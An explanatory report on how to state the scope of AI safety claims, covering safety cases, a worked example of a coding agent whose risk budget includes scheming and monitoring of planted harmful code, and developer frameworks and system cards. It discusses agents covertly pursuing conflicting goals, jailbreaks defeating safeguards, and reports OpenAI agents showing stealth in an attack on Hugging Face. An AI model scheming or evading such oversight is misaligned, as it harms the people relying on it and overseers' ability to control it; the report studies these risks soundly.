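# Stating the scope and validity limits of safety claims about AI models

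## What is a safety claim about an AI model, and what limits it?

A safety claim about an AI model is a statement that the model, or a product built on it, will not cause some harm, or will cause it only with an acceptably low probability. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, rely on such claims to decide whether to release a model and to defend that decision to customers and governments. Engineers in nuclear power, defence and rail have made comparable claims for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary. The central term is "safety case", which means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment.

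Nobody can test the claim "this model is safe" as it stands, because it leaves too much unspecified. "Model" may mean one saved set of numerical weights, or a product name that covers several. The claim also doesn't specify who will use the model, and a hospital, a bank and a teenager with a free account will make different requests, with different tools attached. "Safe" leaves open which harm the speaker means, how much of it would count and how improbable it has to be. The claim has no end date, and it nearly always depends on unstated assumptions, such as that thieves will not copy the weights or that a filter on the outputs will keep working. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, asks readers to try arguing that a house brick is safe. The brick is harmless in a garden wall but can kill someone if dropped from a roof. Kelly concludes that "context-free safety"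 is "impossible to argue", because almost any system becomes unsafe if someone uses it in an unexpected way.

### The engineering formula

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). They spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and to the railways. Regulators had previously relied mostly on prescriptive codes, and operators claimed safety by complying with them. Safety cases required operators to make their own argument that their operations were safe.

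Safety claims have been worded in much the same way since Bishop and Bloomfield (1995), in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, asked for a convincing argument that a system is "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". The UK Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, which most writers on AI safety cases cite, uses nearly the same wording. The claim is that the system is "adequately" (in other versions, "acceptably") safe because absolute safety is impossible, and an engineer can only compare a system with some notion of tolerable risk.

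The formula includes the application and the environment because they affect which inputs the software receives, and so how often it fails. In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, software fails when an input reaches a fault in the design, rather than by wearing out as a pump does. Its reliability therefore depends on the number, size and location of the faults and on the distribution of inputs. For a given piece of software, let F be the set of inputs that trigger a fault, and let D be the distribution of inputs in a given setting. The chance of triggering a fault on any one use is then D(F), the share of D that falls inside F. The same code may hit a fault on one request in ten million in one office and one in a thousand in another. A failure rate measured under one D is therefore weak evidence about the rate under a very different D.

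### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, applied the formula to frontier models and divided a safety case into four components. The objectives state what would count as safe enough. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. They also require the objective to concern an outcome. "We tested the system with the best available methods" may support an argument, but it can't be the objective because it describes the developer's process, and a well-tested system can still cause harm.

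Most of what the bare sentence omits belongs under scope. The table pairs each omission with an example from Buhl and colleagues.

| Missing from "this model is safe" | Component | Example in Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm, how severe, how probable | Objectives | Less than one chance in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths |
| Which system | Scope | A stated architecture, training process and set of safeguards |
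| Which users and setting | Scope | Anyone with a free online account, through an interface that keeps the weights with the developer |
| Which changes the claim tolerates | Scope | One year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software |
| For how long | Scope | Two years |
| On what assumptions | Scope | A safeguard resists jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to defeat it |
| Which uses it leaves out | Scope | Medical diagnosis |

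The old formula takes the system as given and has no entry for tolerated changes. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to list in advance which changes the safety case covers and which require an updated one. They name two candidates, training after release and opening access to more people. In their sketch, the developer includes a margin for expected improvement in the original assessment and must prepare a new case once the improvement has used up that margin.

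Assumptions are the weakest part of a safety claim's scope, because a developer can write one down wherever evidence is missing. The Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), warns that the strength of a safety claim depends on how realistic and credible its assumptions are. Where no evidence can replace an assumption, it recommends that people with direct knowledge of the subject review and agree on the assumption well before they receive the finished report.

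Duration has caused more disagreement. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, attach their claims to a "deployment window", the period during which the system operates in its setting, and require a reassessment before anyone extends it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this isolates the release decision from everything before it. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the argument. The objection has more force against Clymer and colleagues than against Buhl and colleagues, who briefly describe the case as a living document that starts during development and continues after release. It also identifies a real limit of deployment windows, which set a date for regulators to look again but add no evidence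 about how training shaped the model.

### The model and the system around it

In the narrow sense, a model is a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved state is a checkpoint. Several checkpoints may carry the same product name. Any further training produces a new checkpoint, whether it is fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. A checkpoint also needs a scaffold before anyone can use it for real work. The scaffold is the software that supplies tools, memory and standing instructions. Users always deal with a configuration, which is the combination of model version, scaffold and permissions.

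A safety claim may cover an even wider system. Clymer and colleagues use "macrosystem" to mean the models, ordinary software and people that a deployment needs to function safely. Their example consists of the millions of copies of GPT-4 that OpenAI runs, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for restricting the deployment if something goes wrong. On this view, a claim can become false because the company dismissed its reviewers, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

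Developers always test a model in some configuration, however plain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) points out that the common practice of sending questions straight to a model and requiring answers in a fixed format is itself a context. Training may have fitted the model's safe behaviour to that context. Safety results got worse under one of the study's scaffolds, a "map-reduce" design that divides a task among several model calls, but the study could not determine how much of the decline came from the unfamiliar context. The paper also notes that the leading laboratories add scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities, but not when they run the bias, sycophancy and truthfulness benchmarks reported in their model cards.

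The distinction between model and system also determines who can make a claim. A company that buys access to a frontier model and builds a coding tool on it knows its own users and permissions but little about the model's training. The developer is in the opposite position. Other industries deal with this through component safety cases, in which the supplier argues that the part is safe provided that the buyer meets certain conditions, called assumptions of use, and the buyer shows that it meets them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers do not currently offer their customers such cases. A buyer must then work out from general publications what the developer's claim covers, and sometimes even the claim's purpose is unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's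 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the external reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research.

### Inability, safeguards and propensity

Scope also depends on the reason a developer gives for expecting that a model won't cause a particular harm, such as helping a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible reasons into types, three of which cover most claims about present models.

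- An *inability claim*: the model cannot give useful help, even after specialists have trained it to try.
- A *safeguard claim* (Clymer and colleagues call this "control"): the model could help, but a monitor blocks the exchange before the answer reaches the user.
- A *propensity claim* (their "trustworthiness"): the model could help, but it reliably refuses.

An inability claim covers the widest range of settings. As Clymer and colleagues define it, the claim has to hold in any realistic setting, including a server that nobody monitors. To support it, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists the strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The developer fine-tunes the model to do the tasks and shows that it still fails. This effort to bring out what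 a model can do is called elicitation, and the claim is only as reliable as the elicitation. The developer must also argue that the model will keep failing as people modify it during the deployment window. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to find the best possible scaffold for a task. The developer therefore has to argue that the team came close enough to what real attackers would find, or else watch for better scaffolds and reassess.

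A safeguard claim is narrower than an inability claim because it applies only to particular measures in a particular environment. It fails if somebody bypasses those measures or switches them off. However, it can cover a model that is too capable for any inability claim to hold.

The problem of input distributions is most severe for propensity claims. The developer observes good behaviour in tests and infers good behaviour in use, but users collectively may spend far more effort looking for jailbreaks than the testers did. In the notation above, some of the people who generate D are searching for F. Clymer and colleagues also describe "black swans", inputs so rare that a test sample misses them but which still turn up somewhere in a large deployment.

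They describe a fourth type, deference, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers already shown to be trustworthy. They expected developers to move from inability to safeguards, then to propensity and finally to deference as models grew more powerful. Buhl and colleagues also thought that inability could support only early safety cases, because models would eventually cross the capability thresholds. If these predictions are right, developers will first lose inability claims, which apply across the widest range of settings.

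### When the application is not given

The old formula assumes that someone can name the application, which is easy for a railway signal but not for a general-purpose model. Habli and colleagues define such a model as one created without explicit consideration of the final system it will go into, so its application is left unspecified. Buhl and colleagues read "operational context" broadly enough to include release to a mass of users with open-ended purposes, and they acknowledge that the scope of a frontier safety case will therefore tend to be broad. A broad scope is also hard to defend, since nobody can assess every risk scenario individually. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers release models in many different ways and cannot be sure of the downstream effects.

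Frontier safety cases mostly limit the harms they cover but not the uses of the model. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, as do Buhl and colleagues, and their arguments address whether a model has certain dangerous capabilities at all. Habli and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, in contrast to "downstream" claims about a system with a defined job. They consider upstream work essential but see major gaps between it and the more immediate risks of putting general-purpose models into safety-critical products. For example, a sound argument that a model cannot help build a weapon gives a hospital no reason to trust the drug doses the model recommends.

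The alternative is to narrow the uses that the claim covers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving, where engineers define the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate and assess it for those conditions. For a general-purpose model, this would mean a separate risk assessment for each intended use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a narrower claim, that a system is safe when it takes only text inputs from internal data sources and its users are authorised employees. A reviewer can assess that claim more readily than "this model is safe".

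Buhl and colleagues suggest that if assurance becomes harder as capability grows, frontier developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of general release. Risk assessment and safeguards may also improve fast enough to keep the scope broad. If they don't, the authors note that developers cannot sell the excluded uses with assurance and society may have to do without them, so both have an interest in the widest scope that the evidence can support.

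Narrowing a claim also creates work, because excluding a use in a document does not stop anyone from using the model that way. Buhl and colleagues note that the safety case may have to explain how the developer will prevent out-of-scope use, and ASEMS includes similar questions for military projects about how the people concerned will learn of a limitation and who will enforce it. A company with a login page and a fixed set of tools has reasonable answers. It can also make the system halt or hand over to a human when the system detects conditions outside the envelope, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends. A developer that publishes its model's weights has neither option. Anyone can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, so the developer must rely mainly on the inability claim.

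## How can the limits of a claim be written so that they can be checked?

A limit on a safety claim is useful only if somebody can tell when a company has gone past it. An auditor can check a model version, a list of permissions or a date against the company's records, but can do little with a phrase like "for normal use". Barrett and colleagues tried to write a whole claim in checkable terms for RobotCorp, an invented company that builds robots to work alongside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants its programmers to use a coding agent that runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5.

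A team of four worked on the trial for twelve weeks. They began with a proposal to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company, met objections they couldn't answer, and narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for the product development team. Their draft does not show that even this narrower use is safe, because all the evidence for RobotCorp's own controls is still "to be gathered". They changed the decision to match, so the imaginary head of product development now decides only whether to pay for the missing controls and tests, and a decision about deployment would come later. The draft is therefore an exercise in wording and provides no evidence about how safe Gemini 2.5 is.

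### The terms of the claim

The top-level claim is the single statement that a safety case is meant to establish. RobotCorp's top-level claim is that its coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The claim covers the agent as first installed and any updates during that time.

The authors define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that RobotCorp builds with the agent's help. Most incidents are easy to classify under this definition, but it has two gaps. Read literally, it excludes an incident in which a robot crushes one worker's hand, because that is only one casualty, although RobotCorp requires a very low risk of physical harm to its own staff and its customers' staff. The authors also don't say whether several small losses can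 add up to $10 million or whether a single event has to exceed it. Both gaps would be easy to close, and readers can see them only because the authors gave numbers. Google DeepMind's own safety case for Gemini used the term "severe harm" without defining it.

The safety case identifies the agent by its configuration, and RobotCorp vouches for the agent only as RobotCorp has configured it. The model, as Google DeepMind supplies it, counts as part of the environment, along with the internet and the law, so RobotCorp relies on the model but doesn't vouch for it.

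Permissions are the hardest part of the configuration to check, because what the company allows may differ from what the agent can reach. The authors place the safety case and the review process outside the agent's permissions so that it cannot influence the judgement of its own safety. They admit that this exclusion is so far a company policy without technical enforcement, and that forbidden use might go unnoticed. Their list of evidence to be gathered therefore includes a record of the permission settings and results from monitoring for out-of-scope use.

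### How the authors divide the risk

Nobody can argue for the figure of 1 in 10,000 in one step, so the paper divides it among possible causes of harm. It assigns half to harm that involves human malice and half to harm that does not. It then splits the second half equally between mistakes by the agent and scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and intentionally pursuing a goal that conflicts with RobotCorp's intentions.

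| Cause of harm | Highest probability allowed over the window | Where the argument belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case on misuse |
| Mistakes, without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Another separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent, without human malice | 1 in 40,000 | RobotCorp's draft |
| All causes | 1 in 10,000 | |

The arithmetic uses a general rule of probability, that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

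P(harm) ≤ P(malice) + P(mistake) + P(scheming) < 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

The rule holds even if the causes are linked, but it fails if a harmful scenario belongs to no branch, because the sum then omits it. The authors therefore require that every scenario go to exactly one branch, and they assign a scenario with several causes to the branch of the dominant cause. They note that they haven't tested this instruction on mixed cases. For example, a resentful employee might exploit a flaw that the agent introduced by mistake. If the team writing the misuse case considers the agent's mistake dominant, and the team writing the mistakes case considers the employee's action dominant, neither will count the scenario.

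Delegation makes such omissions more likely. The top-level claim covers malice and mistakes, but Barrett and colleagues leave the arguments about them to safety cases that they did not write. Those two branches account for three quarters of the permitted risk. When the team compared its draft with British government guidance on insider threats, it found that it had not considered an agent that helps a malicious outsider reach RobotCorp's systems, or one that influences employees. The draft formally assigns misuse to the other safety case, but the team concedes that in a real project these omissions might mean the engineers had concentrated on the wrong risks. Before relying on a delegated branch, a reviewer would need to see the other safety case and confirm that it uses the same definition of harm, configuration and window.

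The scheming branch also has an arithmetical problem. The paper divides this branch into harm through the robots' code and harm that the agent does directly, for example by diverting company money to pay for computing power. It hasn't yet split the 1 in 40,000 between the two. For now, it allows harm through the code the full amount and requires only an "acceptable residual risk" for direct harm. If harm through the code used up its allowance, nothing would remain for direct harm, and the total could exceed 1 in 10,000.

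### A number without a derivation

The $10 million threshold comes from RobotCorp's requirements, but the 1 in 10,000 target has no stated origin. Barrett and colleagues list the target's missing derivation and the lack of any assessment of confidence in it as an open objection, which they rate as moderate. They treat the problem more seriously elsewhere, where one team member played the manager who must rely on the draft and listed what that manager would not understand. The entry for the target's derivation reads "not at all", and the decision depends on that derivation. Under Barrett and colleagues' rules, the manager must then resolve the gap, find good grounds for trusting someone else who understands it, or decline to decide.

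A derivation matters because no company could check the figure by observing outcomes. If the true probability of harm were exactly 1 in 10,000 per window, a record with no harm would become less than 5% likely only after about 30,000 windows, which would take 7,500 years at four windows a year. A company that renewed the same claim every quarter would also be accepting a risk of up to about 1 in 2,500 a year, and someone would have to explain why that is tolerable for a machine working beside people.

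Support for the figure has to come from smaller quantities that engineers can measure. The draft names one, the proportion of deliberately planted harmful changes that RobotCorp catches before they enter the product code, and calls it E. The draft says the required value of E will be calculated from the 1 in 40,000 allotted to scheming, but it doesn't include the calculation, and it says the 1 in 40,000 needs more justification. Without that calculation and justification, a tester could measure E accurately and still not know whether it was high enough.

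### Updates inside the window

The paper's top-level claim covers every configuration of the agent that RobotCorp uses during the three months. But any change to the model version, scaffold or permissions, such as a move from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, suspends the agent's right to merge code into the shared codebase from which RobotCorp builds its products. The updated agent may still propose changes while engineers repeat the tests, and it regains the right to merge only after passing. This rule keeps the claim from lapsing at the first update, as a claim about one fixed configuration would, and avoids a claim about "the agent, however it changes", which would be impossible to defend.

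Barrett and colleagues describe the three months as a period during which RobotCorp keeps the claim current, without assuming that nothing will change. They compare the rule with the duties that ISO 26262, for road vehicles, and UL 4600, for autonomous products, impose on engineers who modify a system. This is the easiest limit in the draft to audit, because RobotCorp would keep a dated record of its configurations and test results, and the codebase has its own log of merges. Any merge by the agent between a configuration change and the next passed test is a breach.

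The rule depends on RobotCorp learning about each change, so "model version" would have to identify a particular checkpoint and not just a product name. Losing merge rights also blocks only one of the two routes to harm through scheming. An updated agent that can no longer merge code still runs on RobotCorp's systems, where it might reach the company's finances or contracts. The top-level claim still covers the agent there, but the draft has no matching restriction for that route.

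The agent's capability may also grow while the configuration stays the same. As it accumulates context, it may become more familiar with the code and with the people who review it. The team member who assessed the system description named this as a source of doubt, because such growth would not trigger a new round of tests. The paper addresses capability growth through revalidation after an update, which doesn't cover growth that happens without one.

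The draft also gives some protection by tying the value of E to a stated adversary, who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and has read the whole codebase, its history and the review process. An agent that gradually learns the codebase therefore becomes more like an adversary that the tests should already represent. This limit is more robust than one that depends on noticing every improvement, provided that the testers can play the adversary convincingly. The adversary's one fixed restriction is that it cannot write to the systems that check its code, which RobotCorp can verify directly.

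### Three months of work, years of harm

The top-level claim refers to harm over the next three months, but the definition counts harm over the lifetime of the products, and a robot may injure someone years after the agent wrote the faulty code. RobotCorp's claim could therefore cover only accidents before the end of the quarter, or it could cover every later accident that results from the quarter's work, which is far more demanding. The paper's discussion shows that the second reading is intended. For the product-code branch, a clearer wording would be that the code the agent adds during the next three months has less than a stated probability of ever causing unacceptable harm.

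Barrett and colleagues treat the mismatch as a problem of leftover code. If RobotCorp caught the agent scheming and suspended it, its code would remain in robots already shipped, so they call suspension necessary but insufficient. They rely on checks before the code ships and on physical limits built into the robots. A confirmed case of scheming would also trigger an audit of every shipped version that contains the agent's work, and a recall if the audit failed. Harmful code that got past all these measures would count towards the remaining risk, which they record rather than try to argue away.

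One team member was unsure whether such an audit and recall would work at scale, but thought the question could stay open while RobotCorp was deciding whether to fund more work and would matter once it was deciding whether to deploy. That seems right, and it affects what an auditor can verify and when. At the end of the three months, an auditor can use the records to check whether RobotCorp followed the update rule, but not whether the claim about harm was true, because the robots will still be running the code.

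### Why the supplier's safety case did not transfer

Barrett and colleagues had first hoped to reuse a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. A customer might expect to attach that argument to its own safety case, but the team found that RobotCorp could not, partly because Google DeepMind and outside reviewers had left objections to the argument unresolved.

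Even a sounder argument would not have covered RobotCorp's use of the model. The developer made its claim for use inside Google, and assumed that Google's oversight of its employees and systems was in place. RobotCorp would not get that oversight by buying the model. The paper concludes that the document, although presented as an inability case, was really a safeguard case.

The thresholds didn't match either. The definition of "severe harm", adopted from the outside reviewers, is harm of more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recounts an accident that falls between the two. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. A developer could truthfully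 claim that its model will not cause severe harm in the billion-dollar sense even if the model went on to cause a loss of that size, which is 46 times what RobotCorp can accept.

An inability claim that made no assumptions about oversight would suit customers well. Like Buhl and colleagues, the authors doubt that developers can keep making such claims for their most capable systems, citing the stealth and awareness of their situation that OpenAI's agents showed in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A convincing propensity claim that covered every setting would suit customers equally well, but the authors know of no safety case that makes one. Customers therefore have to design their own safeguards and prove that they work, which the authors call a major structural problem for a technology with millions of downstream users.

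### Assumptions of use

Other industries have standards for how a supplier communicates its assumptions of use to customers. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, requires a safety manual for every component that a supplier describes as compliant. The 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that the company assembling the system usually does not know the component's design in detail and must rely on the manufacturer's information.

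ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of that standard, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle system in mind. Microchip sells chips on this basis, and its safety manual shows how assumptions of use work. Microchip calculated its failure rates on the assumption that customers would meet a list of conditions, so customers can see what those rates depend on. A customer who does not meet a condition must show that an alternative is about as effective, or that the condition is irrelevant because, for example, the customer doesn't use that part of the chip. Failing that, the customer must estimate how much the failure rate will rise. If the customer does none of these things, Microchip's failure analysis is no longer valid for the customer's product.

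Railway engineers also have a rule that keeps conditions from being lost between documents. BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British edition of the signalling standard EN 50129, lets railways in different countries accept each other's approvals of generic products, but not of specific applications. In Ireland, the *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* from the railway regulator, CRR, allows a project to cite a generic safety case for a product, but only a safety case for the specific application can support putting the system into service. That case must account for every condition in the cases it depends on. The project must either meet each condition or pass it on in writing to whoever relies on the project next.

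In the RobotCorp example, the model developer would write the generic case and RobotCorp the specific one. RobotCorp would meet some of the developer's conditions itself and pass others on to the factories that buy its robots. It would also add its own conditions. The draft already depends on one, which is that people near the robots follow the workplace rules. Only the factory can enforce those rules.

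Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply three kinds of component document with their models.

| Document | What the developer would provide | What RobotCorp could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety application conditions | The assumptions under which the developer's claim holds, and the customer's obligations | Check each condition against its own controls |
| Failure and vulnerability analysis | Known ways in which the model fails, could be attacked or could scheme, with an analysis of reliability | List hazards without having to reconstruct them from outside |
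| Capability data | Test results for an identified configuration, in a form that customers can use | Decide how skilled an adversary its safeguards must withstand |

The application conditions follow the examples from industry, including railways, most closely. The capability data would also help with RobotCorp's update rule, because if results were tied to an identified configuration, the company could see when the supplier's evidence no longer described the model in use.

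The comparison with microchips is weakest when a customer cannot meet a condition. Microchip's customer can then estimate how much the failure rate will rise. A model's failure rate depends on the requests it receives and what its permissions let it do, and a scheming model would choose when to misbehave. RobotCorp could not make that estimate unless somebody had tested the model without the condition. For most conditions, it would have to comply or show that it had an equally good alternative.

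## How do AI developers state the limits of their own claims?

Customers of real developers have to collect the limits of a claim from several kinds of document, whereas RobotCorp's managers had a single draft to check. A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A system card accompanies a new model and reports the company's tests of it. A risk report covers particular threats across the company's models, including when its own staff use them.

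### Thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at Critical could open a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

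"Severe harm" here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI notes that its safety work also addresses many lesser harms, but the thresholds don't cover them. A finding that a model is below High would therefore be of little use to RobotCorp, whose limit of $10 million is more than ten thousand times lower. OpenAI has also set no threshold for nuclear and radiological threats, which it lists as a subject for research, so a model could be below High in every tracked category without any finding about nuclear weapons.

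Some thresholds include a fixed baseline. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it helps a novice meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. This stops a company from comparing each model only with its slightly weaker predecessor and finding no significant increase each time. One test for the Critical threshold in self-improvement is met when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, since nobody could confirm it until those months had passed. The alternative test, a superhuman research agent, should give earlier warning.

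Companies also reword their thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the more demanding CB-2. The company's card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) places the model above CB-1 but below CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In version 3.3 of the policy, the test is whether the model could stand in for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. However, a model that greatly helped a moderately funded team of experts, without replacing a world-leading one, would seem to meet the earlier description but not the later one. "CB-2 not reached" may therefore mean different things in cards from before and after the change.

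### What each document covers

Anthropic often describes a new model's risk by comparing it with another model. *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) rates the risk from misalignment as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) relies on the company's earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5.

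Anthropic's risk reports have a broader scope. The 2025 pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take on their own initiative, and extended its conclusion to some future models. The February 2026 report included a section on models that automate research. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July. He thought such a gap between cut-off and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but was now quite long. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card nine days after the cut-off.

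OpenAI's statements are spread across more documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses definitions from American and European law and applies to models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company's *Safety* page lists the October document on a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as an addendum to the Astra card, so readers need both documents to know what OpenAI claims for Terra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) deals with models still in training.

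The table sets these documents beside Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, which RobotCorp had hoped to reuse.

| Document | Model | Setting and safeguards | Threshold or conclusion | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pilot risk report (2025) | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and some later models | Use inside and outside the company | Sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" | Later models must fall within a stated scope |
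| Anthropic, risk report on automated research (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models | Research in any field | Catastrophic risk "very low" | Excludes more capable models |
| Anthropic, system card (May 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Tests before release | Does not advance the capability frontier | Relies on comparison with a more capable model |
| Anthropic, system card (June 2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 | Tests before release | Alignment risk "very low" | Gives no figure for the rise over earlier Sonnet models |
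| Anthropic, system card (July 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | Tests before release | No new concerning alignment properties | Relies on the assessment of Fable 5 |
| Anthropic, system card (September 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Release | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | Depends on the current wording of CB-2 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity finding (September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | Full capability, whatever the safeguards | Critical reached | Does not describe the product with safeguards on |
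| OpenAI, training guidelines (September 2026) | Frontier models in training | Reinforcement learning, with containment and monitoring | No overall risk threshold | Excludes internal and external deployment |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Models that meet legal definitions | External deployment | "Systemic" risks as the law defines them | Covers internal use only in some cases |
| Google DeepMind, safety case on scheming | Gemini 2.5 | Use inside Google, under Google's oversight | No "severe harm" through scheming | Does not transfer to outside customers |

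The summaries of Anthropic's cards identify each model by its product name and not by its checkpoint.

Readers also need to know whether safeguards were on during a test, because this changes what the result means. OpenAI's framework requires a capability evaluation, which tries to measure everything the model can do, so a refusal would hide what is being measured. It also requires an assessment of how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place, where a refusal is evidence that the safeguards work. A model can therefore be at the Critical capability level while the product built on it is acceptably safe, provided that the safeguards hold. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities.

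### "Reached" and "not reached"

Capability tests give lopsided evidence. When a model completes a task, the testers learn that it can do the task. When it fails, they learn only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that much computing time. Let c(e) be the level of capability that a model shows under elicitation e, and let T be the threshold. The two findings are then:

- *Reached*: c(e) ≥ T for at least one realistic e.
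- *Not reached*: c(e) < T for every realistic e.

One well-documented success proves that a model can do a task, but no number of failures can prove that it can't, because somebody may later find a better way to elicit the capability. A developer who claims that a model can't do a task therefore also needs to argue that the elicitation it used was adequate.

The definition of Critical for cybersecurity makes "not reached" harder still to defend, because a model can qualify in two ways. A model with tools qualifies if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened (well-defended) critical systems and write working attacks for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI can report that a model has reached Critical by demonstrating either capability,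 but it must argue against both to report that a model hasn't. The words "many" and "hardened" are also open to interpretation, so two testers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model has reached Critical.

Developers used to support the claim that a model had not reached a capability threshold by showing that it failed proxy tasks easier than the real danger. As models improve, they pass these tasks, which removes that evidence but doesn't prove that the danger exists. A critical forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, describes this happening with Claude Opus 4.6. With one experimental scaffold, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task, exceeding both the 100-fold threshold and the 300-fold mark that corresponds to about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached the next threshold for autonomy, but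 acknowledged being in a "gray zone". According to the post, that judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members and on qualitative impressions.

A survey of people who work with the model every day is evidence, and they may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. Outsiders with access to the model can challenge a benchmark result by trying to beat it, but to challenge the survey they would need to know what Anthropic asked, whom it asked and how much the answers differed.

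### "Cannot rule out" and "treated as High"

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach the Critical threshold, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* likewise described internal evaluations indicating that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said that the model was at Critical.

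The September finding did not refute the August statement, because "cannot rule out" describes the developer's evidence and can be true of a model on either side of the threshold. To refute the statement, a critic would have to show that the evidence OpenAI already held in August settled which side Astra was on. The statement would then have been too cautious if the evidence showed that Astra was below the threshold, or would have understated what the company knew if it showed that Astra was above.

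This makes "cannot rule out" easy for a company to claim, and the claim's practical value depends on what the company does next. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but the rules don't clearly cover a model that only might be Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also reported keeping its largest planned training run on hold.

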